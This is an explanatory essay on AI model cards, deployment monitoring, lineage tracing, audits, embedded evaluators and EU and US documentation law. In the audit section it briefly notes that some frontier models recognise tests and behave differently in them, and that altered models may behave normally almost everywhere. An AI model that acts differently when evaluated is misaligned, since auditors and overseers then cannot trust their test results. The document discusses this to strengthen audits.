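The card reports the share of abusive images that the classifier flags (its detection rate) by the estimated race of the child. This rate is about 61.3% for images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups, according to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026).

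Suppose a site receives 10 million images a month, of which 1,000, or one in 10,000, are abusive. At a detection rate of 85%, the classifier flags 850 of these and misses 150. It also flags some harmless images, and the share it flags is the false positive rate. A developer can measure this rate on its own test images, but the rate on a particular site depends on what people upload there and on the threshold the site chooses. If the site's rate is 0.03%, the classifier flags about 3,000 harmless images, so 78% of the roughly 3,850 flagged images are false alarms.

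With the same error rates, the share of false alarms changes greatly with the prevalence, the proportion of uploaded images that are abusive:

| Prevalence | Abusive images flagged | Harmless images flagged | False alarms as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,500 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 850 | 3,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85 | 3,000 | 97% |

A result from one platform may therefore not carry over to another. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. The error rates assumed here would produce about the same figure on a platform where one image in 1,100 was abusive. A site with a tenth of that prevalence should expect mostly false alarms from the same classifier at the same threshold. ROOST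 notes that the model card explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can look very different on real traffic.

OpenAI also estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). But these figures don't help a site decide how many reviewers to hire, because precision could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%.

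To see how the racial gap affects the decision, suppose 200 of the 1,000 abusive images show children tagged as Black. The classifier detects 61.3% of these, so it misses about 77. If it detects 87% of the other 800, it misses 104. Children tagged as Black then appear in 20% of the abusive images but 43% of the missed ones. Hiring more reviewers would not help these children, because reviewers see only the images that the classifier flags. The site could lower the threshold for all images, which would catch more abuse but raise more false alarms, or it could put more effort into user reports.

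Several further facts could change the site's decision:

| Fact to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Prevalence on this site | It can move the share of false alarms from 26% to 97% |
| False positive rate on this site's images | At 0.3% instead of 0.03%, reviewers would see about 30,000 false alarms a month |
| Number of test images behind each group's rate | With 100 images, 61.3% could plausibly mean anything from 52% to 71%; with 1,000, from 58% to 64% |
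| Performance on video | OpenAI has not tested it, so a site that hosts mostly video has little to go on |

The site can measure how many flags are false alarms by having staff review every flag in a month's trial. At three minutes per image, reviewing 3,850 flags would take about 190 hours. But the site can't easily measure how much abuse the classifier misses, because that requires a collection of confirmed abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most places. OpenAI could measure this only because the National Center gave it controlled access to images from past cases. Deployers therefore depend on the developer's card most for the detection rate.

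Margaret Mitchell also co-wrote the assessment by Rodriguez and colleagues. They argue that the card advances child safety and that OpenAI deserves credit for revealing the racial gap, but should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers publish no cards. They also object to the card's use of US racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance. Camille François, another co-author, works at ROOST.

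The hope that disclosure will narrow the gap rests on a precedent in image recognition, where racial bias fell after transparency increased. There, outside researchers tested companies' face recognition products and published the results with the companies' names. A developer that reports on itself is under less pressure, especially if its competitors report nothing and so look no worse.

Even so, deployers would be worse off without such figures. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* describes how safety teams that lack them set thresholds wrongly, send reviewers to the wrong places or abandon a tool. ROOST's review software displays a model card for every outside tool connected to it and leaves fields empty where the developer has supplied nothing, so that buyers can see what is missing.

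### Monitoring a model in use

A published miss rate can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because the inputs change. Tenants may start sending shorter messages from their phones, or a cold winter may bring more emails about heating. The deployer has to supply information about these changes.

Patra, a model card repository built for the ICICLE AI Institute research programme, is designed to take in such information. *AI/ML Model Cards in Edge AI Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) describes how it supports benchmarking a model both after initial training and later in its life. "Edge" refers to computers close to where the data arise, such as a device attached to a camera in a field. A model may perform differently there than in the laboratory, so a card that gains measurements from each place of use is more informative than one that is not updated after release.

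AI agents can also query Patra's cards. The paper measures the extra time added by two protocols for these queries: REST, which handles each request separately, and the Model Context Protocol, which keeps a session open over several requests. The paper calls the prospects for accountability encouraging, but a speed test can't show whether anyone will act on the usage data.

For the housing classifier, one month's usage entry might be:

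```
model: housing-triage, version 2
period: February
threshold: 0.5
marked urgent: 600
  confirmed by staff: 500
marked not urgent: 2,400
  checked at random: 200
  found to be urgent: 12
```

The last two lines matter most. If staff read every email, as the card requires, the office can count the misses directly. With a backlog of 3,000 emails, they may read only those marked urgent, and the log would then include the 100 false alarms but none of the misses. Here the staff also checked 200 of the other emails and found that 12 (6%) were urgent. Applied to all 2,400, that rate suggests the system missed about 144 of 644 urgent emails, or 22%. Allowing for the small sample, the miss rate is plausibly between 14% and 33%, so it is probably worse than the 11% recorded for version 1.

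The office can't tell from this entry whether version 2 is a worse model or the February emails were harder. It could run version 1 on the same 200 emails to find out, if the company kept the file and recorded its hash.

### Investigating an incident

Suppose the email "no heating, baby ill" sat unread for nine days and the child ended up in hospital. The published card helps an investigator to learn what the company had tested and warned about, but the office's own log is needed to establish what happened. Different entries in the log would point to different causes:

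| Entry for the email | Likely cause | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.62, marked urgent, opened after nine days | Too few staff, or a queue that nobody watched | The office |
| Score 0.34; the office had raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 in January | A change that made the published miss rate invalid | The office |
| Score 0.04; the card gives emails under five words as untested | A fault in the model, in use the company had not tested | The company and the office |
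| Score 0.04; the card claims good results on short emails | A fault in the model, and perhaps a false record | The company, and possibly the base model's developer |

An investigator can use this table only if the office saved each email's score, the threshold and the model version at the time. The company may also have to show what the model card contained on the day of the incident, because no one could have acted on a warning added later.

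If the fault comes from the base model, small-english-lm, other organisations may soon have the same accident. Investigators then have to search for every product built on that model.

### Finding every product built on one base model

A base model is usually linked to a product through several steps. For example, small-english-lm might lead to a fine-tuned model, then to a compressed version of that model, and then to a product that runs the compressed version. A search that starts from the base model reaches the product only if somebody has recorded all three links. If each link has an 80% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the search has about a 51% chance of reaching the product (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

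Suppose 1,000 products descend from the base model at different distances:

| Links from base model to product | Products | Chance of finding each | Products found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| 2 | 300 | 64% | 192 |
| 3 | 500 | 51% | 256 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 608 |

Finding 95% of the products three links away would require recording about 98.3% of links. In practice, blank fields tend to cluster, so the links are not independent. Suppose half the chains have every link recorded, and in the other half each link has a 60% chance of being recorded. The average is still 80%, but the search now finds 61% of the three-link chains. All the misses are in the badly documented half, which may well contain the most careless deployers.

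American politicians recently raised a question that depends on this kind of search. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

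To comply with such a ban, a contractor would have to know that none of its products descends from a barred model. A search for known descendants can't establish this. With the table's figures, the search would miss 392 of the 1,000 affected products, and a contractor that assumed unlisted products were allowed would keep using them. Composer 2, the Cursor model built on Kimi K2.5, would have been missing from the results until a user noticed the internal identifier.

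An auditor can do better by starting from the product and working back. If the supplier names a fine-tuned model whose base model field is blank, the auditor knows where the chain breaks and which developer to ask, whereas a search from the base model wouldn't show that anything is missing. With this approach, each company also only has to know its immediate supplier, and it can require that information in a contract. If a developer doesn't answer and the model's weights are downloadable, the auditor can compare them with those of likely ancestors.

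The final link, from a model to the commercial products that use it, is the weakest because model repositories rarely record it. An AI bill of materials for each product could supply this information. Without one, a regulator could have a complete record of which models were derived from which and still not know which of them hospitals were using.

Lineage also addresses only part of the House chairs' concern. It can show that a product descends from a Chinese model, but not that the model contains anything harmful, or that an American model doesn't. A faulty or altered model may behave normally in nearly every situation, so someone still has to test it.

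### Whether documents can replace tests

That limit applies to document-based audits in general. An auditor who only reads the housing company's card can check whether it is complete and consistent, but will learn almost nothing about faults the company never looked for. The audit can do harm if the office takes a "passed" stamp as evidence that somebody tested the model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even testing can give false assurance when auditors have too little access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, so a model may pass every test because the auditor didn't try the inputs on which it fails. White-box access, which includes the weights, lets an auditor search for those inputs more efficiently, study the model's internal workings, and fine-tune the model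 to see whether a dangerous ability is hidden rather than absent. If black-box testing is insufficient, reading documents without any testing must give even weaker assurance.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system, that auditors can choose new inputs instead of relying on past results, and that the method works for any kind of model. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong, because some current frontier models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, and because a deployed product may add safeguards or built-in instructions that are absent when the model is tested alone.

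Auditors still need records despite both arguments. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, data, deployment details and internal test results, partly because it lets them design better-targeted tests. Internal auditors collect documents before testing for the same reason.

In the housing classifier's test set, only 20 of the 800 urgent emails, or 2.5%, came from older second-language writers. An auditor who tests 200 randomly chosen urgent emails should expect about five from this group, with about three misses. Those three are easy to overlook among the 20 or so misses in the whole sample, especially if the auditor has not sorted the emails by age and language. An auditor who has read the card can collect and test half as many emails, all 100 of them urgent and from that group, see about 60 misses, and estimate the group's miss rate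 to within about ten percentage points.

But relying on a record can also lead an auditor to miss a fault. The card for the housing classifier has detailed figures on age and language but nothing on the word "no". An auditor who tests only what the card mentions will confirm the company's figures and miss the most dangerous problem. A developer who wants to hide a weakness could exploit this by documenting several minor ones at length. Auditors should therefore spend part of their budget on tests that are not based on the record, using inputs such as random emails, very short emails and complaints collected from tenants. They should also report how they divided their effort between checking the company's claims and searching for new faults.

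### Evaluators inside the developer

A frontier developer's public record leaves out much of what an auditor needs, including some information that is dangerous or commercially sensitive. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic gave this as the reason for a new arrangement with METR, which had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Under the arrangement, outsiders would see the confidential evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions.

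A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The terms differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with six staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them | The assessors publish independently |
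| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Employee-like access is better for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. An evaluator can see an unexpected test result, ask a colleague about it and request the files. A fixed scope makes that harder, but four organisations with different methods may notice different problems and can check one another's conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, though it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

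The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced a report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

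Readers therefore have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement to the extent that METR is independent and competent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The evidence on independence comes partly from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where the rules would disqualify auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit.

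Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms. The lack of a veto and METR's right to disclose redactions partly address the worry about suppressed findings. They don't address the point about authority, because METR can report a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it or continue giving METR access.

Access alone doesn't make an evaluation reliable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. For a test to be repeatable, its record needs the same details as any other evaluation record, even if only a second evaluator with the same access may see them.

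METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table serves the same purpose in an audit as the label "withheld, available to auditors" on a field in a model record. Readers can see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, and anyone with the power to demand that evidence can see what to ask for.

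## Who must keep records, who may see them and what follows

Unlike METR, a public authority can have the legal power to make a company answer, and several governments have begun to create such powers. Their laws differ in what developers must record, who may see the records and in what form, and what happens to those that refuse. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. The United States has state laws for the largest developers and a few federal rules for particular buyers and products.

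### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a provider. Under the European Union's *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose AI models have had three record-keeping duties since 2 August 2025:

| Record | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model and the results | The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models | On request |
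| Information about the model's abilities and limits | Downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Without having to ask |
| Summary of the content used for training | Everyone | By the time the model reaches the EU market |

Many models fall outside these rules. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines use a threshold of more than 10²³ training operations. The seven-billion-parameter model in the earlier energy example took 8.4 × 10²², so it would fall just below the threshold, but training it on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of two trillion would put it above. A model as small as small-english-lm would probably be exempt, no matter how many public offices ran models derived from it.

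The housing company would be exempt too. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change is large, which the guidelines put at about a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter model on 40,000 emails takes less than a ten-thousandth of that.

Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if they meet certain conditions, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that they are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers of exempt models must still publish the summary of training content. Anyone may build on these models, so they can have some of the longest chains of derived models.

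### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* sets out the first two duties as fields to fill in. The form is part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

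The form covers the model's identity and base models, its design, licence and distribution, its intended uses, the training process, the data, and the computing and energy used. Crosses beside each entry show which of three audiences it is for. Some facts go to different audiences in different detail:

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models it was built from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
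| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider cleaned the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the files, or address of the service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Computing used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
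| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The extra precision lets the AI Office check one entry against another. The form's sample entries, which only illustrate the format, include 400,000 days on A100 chips, 200,000 days on H100 chips and 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At their maximum 16-bit speed, the chips could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. A provider that submitted all three figures for one model would therefore be claiming 86% of the maximum, more than twice the share assumed in the earlier example, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask how it achieved this. A national authority could not do this calculation because it sees only an order of magnitude and a range of months.

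Downstream providers do not receive the hash under the form, although they could use it to confirm that they had the right file. The form also has no entry for test results, even though Article 53 requires them in the technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk report their evaluations to the AI Office in a separate safety document. For other models, a provider could complete every field without disclosing how often the model fails.

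The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) adds rules for keeping and sharing the documentation. Signatories update it when the facts change and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market. Because the period runs from the model's release, a provider that releases a model in 2026 and revises its documentation in 2034 can delete the older version in 2036. Until then, an investigator can find out what the record contained on the day of an accident.

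Authorities can see these records only on request. The AI Office has to give a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary to its task. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Downstream providers receive their part without asking and can request more if they need it to understand the model's limits. Signatories normally have to answer those requests within 14 days. If small-english-lm were covered, the housing company could ask the developer whether it had tested the model on short messages containing "no". The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this information.

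### The public summary of training content

Providers can't choose their own format for the public summary. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission's template is mandatory, including for open models. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a different level of detail for each source of data:

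| Source | What the provider has to publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Names of the crawlers (the programs that collect pages), dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
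| Users' data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its services |
| Text or images generated by AI | Names of the general-purpose models that produced them, if those are on the market |

The provider gives the total amount of data only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, which had proposed its own template, criticises the Commission for choosing such ranges over precise figures on size and composition.

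The list of domains is more detailed, but it favours the owners of large sites. A provider that scraped two million domains would have to list 200,000, or only 1,000 if it were a smaller company. A small forum would probably not be on either list. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions from the owners of such sites but doesn't require it.

The summary would only sometimes help the regulator find which models had used forum-posts. A provider would have to name that dataset if it was public and large, but might only have to describe it as "social media text" if it was private and little known. A modified model's summary covers only the new data and links to the original model's summary where one is available, so the regulator would also have to follow those links.

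### What providers have published

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found five summaries when they searched in January 2026, none from a major provider. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the duty to publish them. Five days after it gained that power, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab found the summaries hard to locate, partly because OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page, separate from its model documentation.

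None of the providers named the websites it had crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version they had used, so readers couldn't look up which pages were in it. Some entries were too vague to verify. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

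The lab's later count, in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had risen to 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64 for transparency and usefulness. For usefulness, 27 of the 64 got D+ or lower. These are some of the grades:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
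| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades reflect one group's reading of the law, but they show that developers can fill in the template well. The best summaries came mostly from small European projects that build open models.

The lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none. Four are versions of IBM's Granite, although IBM ranked first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can disclose a lot of information without putting it in the form the law requires or where people can find it.

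### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

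The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

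The requests covered copyright and safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which drew on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had contacted providers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

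A provider that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. A refusal alone can lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before fining a provider for withholding the record.

The requests may already have had an effect. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, but its later list also includes summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. New models or a more thorough search could explain some of the increase, and the number of missing summaries on the lab's lists also rose, from 20 to 46.

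*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results.

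The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also ask the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing, and it can appoint independent experts after checking their ties to providers. A provider can't lawfully refuse the Commission, whereas the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have access by agreement with those companies.

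The results may still stay out of public view, because the Commission doesn't disclose trade secrets from its proceedings. But it can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

### High-risk systems and their public database

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. These rules matter more for the housing classifier because they cover finished products and the organisations that use them. A later law postponed the rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

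Providers of most high-risk systems will have to register them in an EU database. An entry will give the provider's name, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, its status, the countries where it is available, and the instructions for use. Public authorities will also have to register the systems they use, with a summary of their assessment of the effects on people's rights. The Act requires the public part of the database to be machine-readable. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only authorities can see.

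The database could therefore help connect a product to the public offices that run it, a link that model repositories lack. But its required entries don't include the model inside the product. Providers have to describe their use of other companies' models in their technical documentation, which authorities can request. A regulator could list every registered system used by housing offices, but would have to check each provider's documentation to find out which systems descend from small-english-lm.

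The housing classifier might not be in the database. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that ranks emergency calls, but it may not cover a similar program that ranks repair emails. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many are not ready. The Chinese news outlet Yicai, citing a European Parliament briefing, reported that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025.

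### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 1,200 times as many as were used to train the seven-billion-parameter model. When they release such a model, they must publish a report with its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and publish a safety framework.

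The law lets developers put this information in a model card or system card, so the largest companies can comply with documents much like those they already publish. It doesn't require them to name a base model, describe the training data or report results by group. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the large developers.

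California's AB 2013 took effect on the same day and covers what SB 53 leaves out. It applies to generative AI systems of any size released since 2022. Developers have to post a summary of their training datasets that covers 12 items, including the sources or owners, the number of data points (which can be a range), the collection dates, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. The law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. It sets no penalty, so enforcement would have to rely on other law, such as the state's rules on unfair competition.

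New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The Illinois law is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls a first for a state law. These audits are required even if nobody has complained, whereas under the other laws an authority may investigate a record.

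These three frontier laws are about catastrophic risk. None would have required a record of the housing classifier, or of any model that a small company fine-tuned from another small model.

### Federal purchasing and health software

The US government uses contracts to obtain some documentation. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies how to buy large language models under an executive order on political neutrality in AI. Agencies must obtain model, system or data cards, the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a way for users to report problems. These documents go to the buyer and don't have to be made public. A vendor that doesn't supply them risks losing the sale, which may matter more to it than a fine. The guidance sets no common data format, so two agencies that buy the same model could receive different documents.

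Health software is the clearest case of a government reconsidering model cards. In late 2023, the federal health department completed a rule requiring developers of certified health record software to give users up to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include its intended use, uses to avoid, the make-up of the training data, and tests of accuracy and fairness. A developer that didn't comply could lose its certification.

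In December 2025 the department proposed dropping what it called the model card requirements, as part of a wider plan to reduce regulation, and it took comments until 27 February 2026. Hospital purchasing staff need the facts on a model card before they choose a tool, and an investigator needs them after a patient comes to harm. The proposal would have some merit if doctors were the only audience, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read 31 facts about a risk score. Without the requirements, a hospital could still demand these facts by contract, though a small clinic would have little bargaining power.

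### Public or confidential records

Most of the detailed records described here are confidential. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The report objects to this trend, arguing that private disclosure alone can't create trust and accountability. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

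One practical advantage of making records public is that outsiders can see which ones are missing. Researchers in Dublin could list 46 models without a training summary because the law requires summaries to be public. No outsider could make such a list for the Model Documentation Form. If a provider leaves half of the form empty, nobody will know until the AI Office asks, and the AI Office can't ask about everything. Publicity also brings in people who know things regulators don't, such as the owner of a scraped website or a tenant whose email nobody answered.

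Developers reply that some facts are valuable because competitors don't have them. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The Commission accepted part of this argument when it decided not to require developers to disclose the exact mix of training data, since a rival could copy a good mix without paying for the experiments behind it.

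The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that a training-data summary published in Europe could expose a provider to lawsuits in the US, where courts have yet to settle whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. Some developers might therefore not release their models in the EU, which would deprive European users of them. But lawsuits are one way to hold providers accountable, and fear of them is a poor reason to hide facts from the people whose rights are at stake. The Law Society notes that rightsholders still have to prove that a provider used their work, which is difficult when they can't see the data.

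Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, and it covers more than jailbreak methods. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights helps thieves. Companies may also be more candid with a regulator that won't publish their answers. But these arguments apply to particular facts rather than whole records, and naming the base model on a model's card, for example, doesn't help anyone steal the model.

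Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, suggest deciding what to disclose based on who will read it and what they have to decide. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which is a client of Allison-Hope's.) The Commission's form already sorts facts by audience, but has no column for the public. A reasonable first step would be to publish the entries that go to all three existing audiences, such as the base models, the intended uses and the types of training data. Thousands of downstream companies may receive these facts about a popular model, so withholding them from the public is unlikely to protect much, even if those companies have to keep them confidential. The exact computing figures, the data mix and the security measures can stay with the AI Office.

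### Which records software can search

Publishing a record does not make it searchable. This table compares the main records in the EU and US rules:

| Record | Who can read it | Can software search it across models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Authorities on request; downstream providers in part | No. Each provider keeps its own file |
| EU summary of training content | Everyone | No. The summaries are separate documents on providers' sites |
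| EU database of high-risk systems | Mostly everyone, once the rules apply | Yes, but not by base model |
| California's SB 53 reports | Everyone, apart from redactions | No common format |
| California's AB 2013 summaries | Everyone | No common format |
| Cards supplied to US federal agencies | The agency that buys the model | No common format |

The only searchable collection in the table covers products, not models. For everything else, a regulator has to know which company to ask or which page to read. The form shows which models a given model was built from, but not which models others later built from it. To find all of those later models, the AI Office would have to ask every provider that might have used the original, and justify each request.

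The EU could improve this without asking providers for new information. The Commission's template is a six-page word-processor file, though the Commission says it aims to offer an online form. In *Recommendations* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz propose a central portal for all the summaries, with more structured fields and an explicit link to the base model's summary. The template already has a field for the models a provider built on. If providers entered those names in a shared database, anyone could follow the links from one general-purpose model to the next, as in the two-line query for small-english-lm. The search would still miss models below the threshold and the products built on them.
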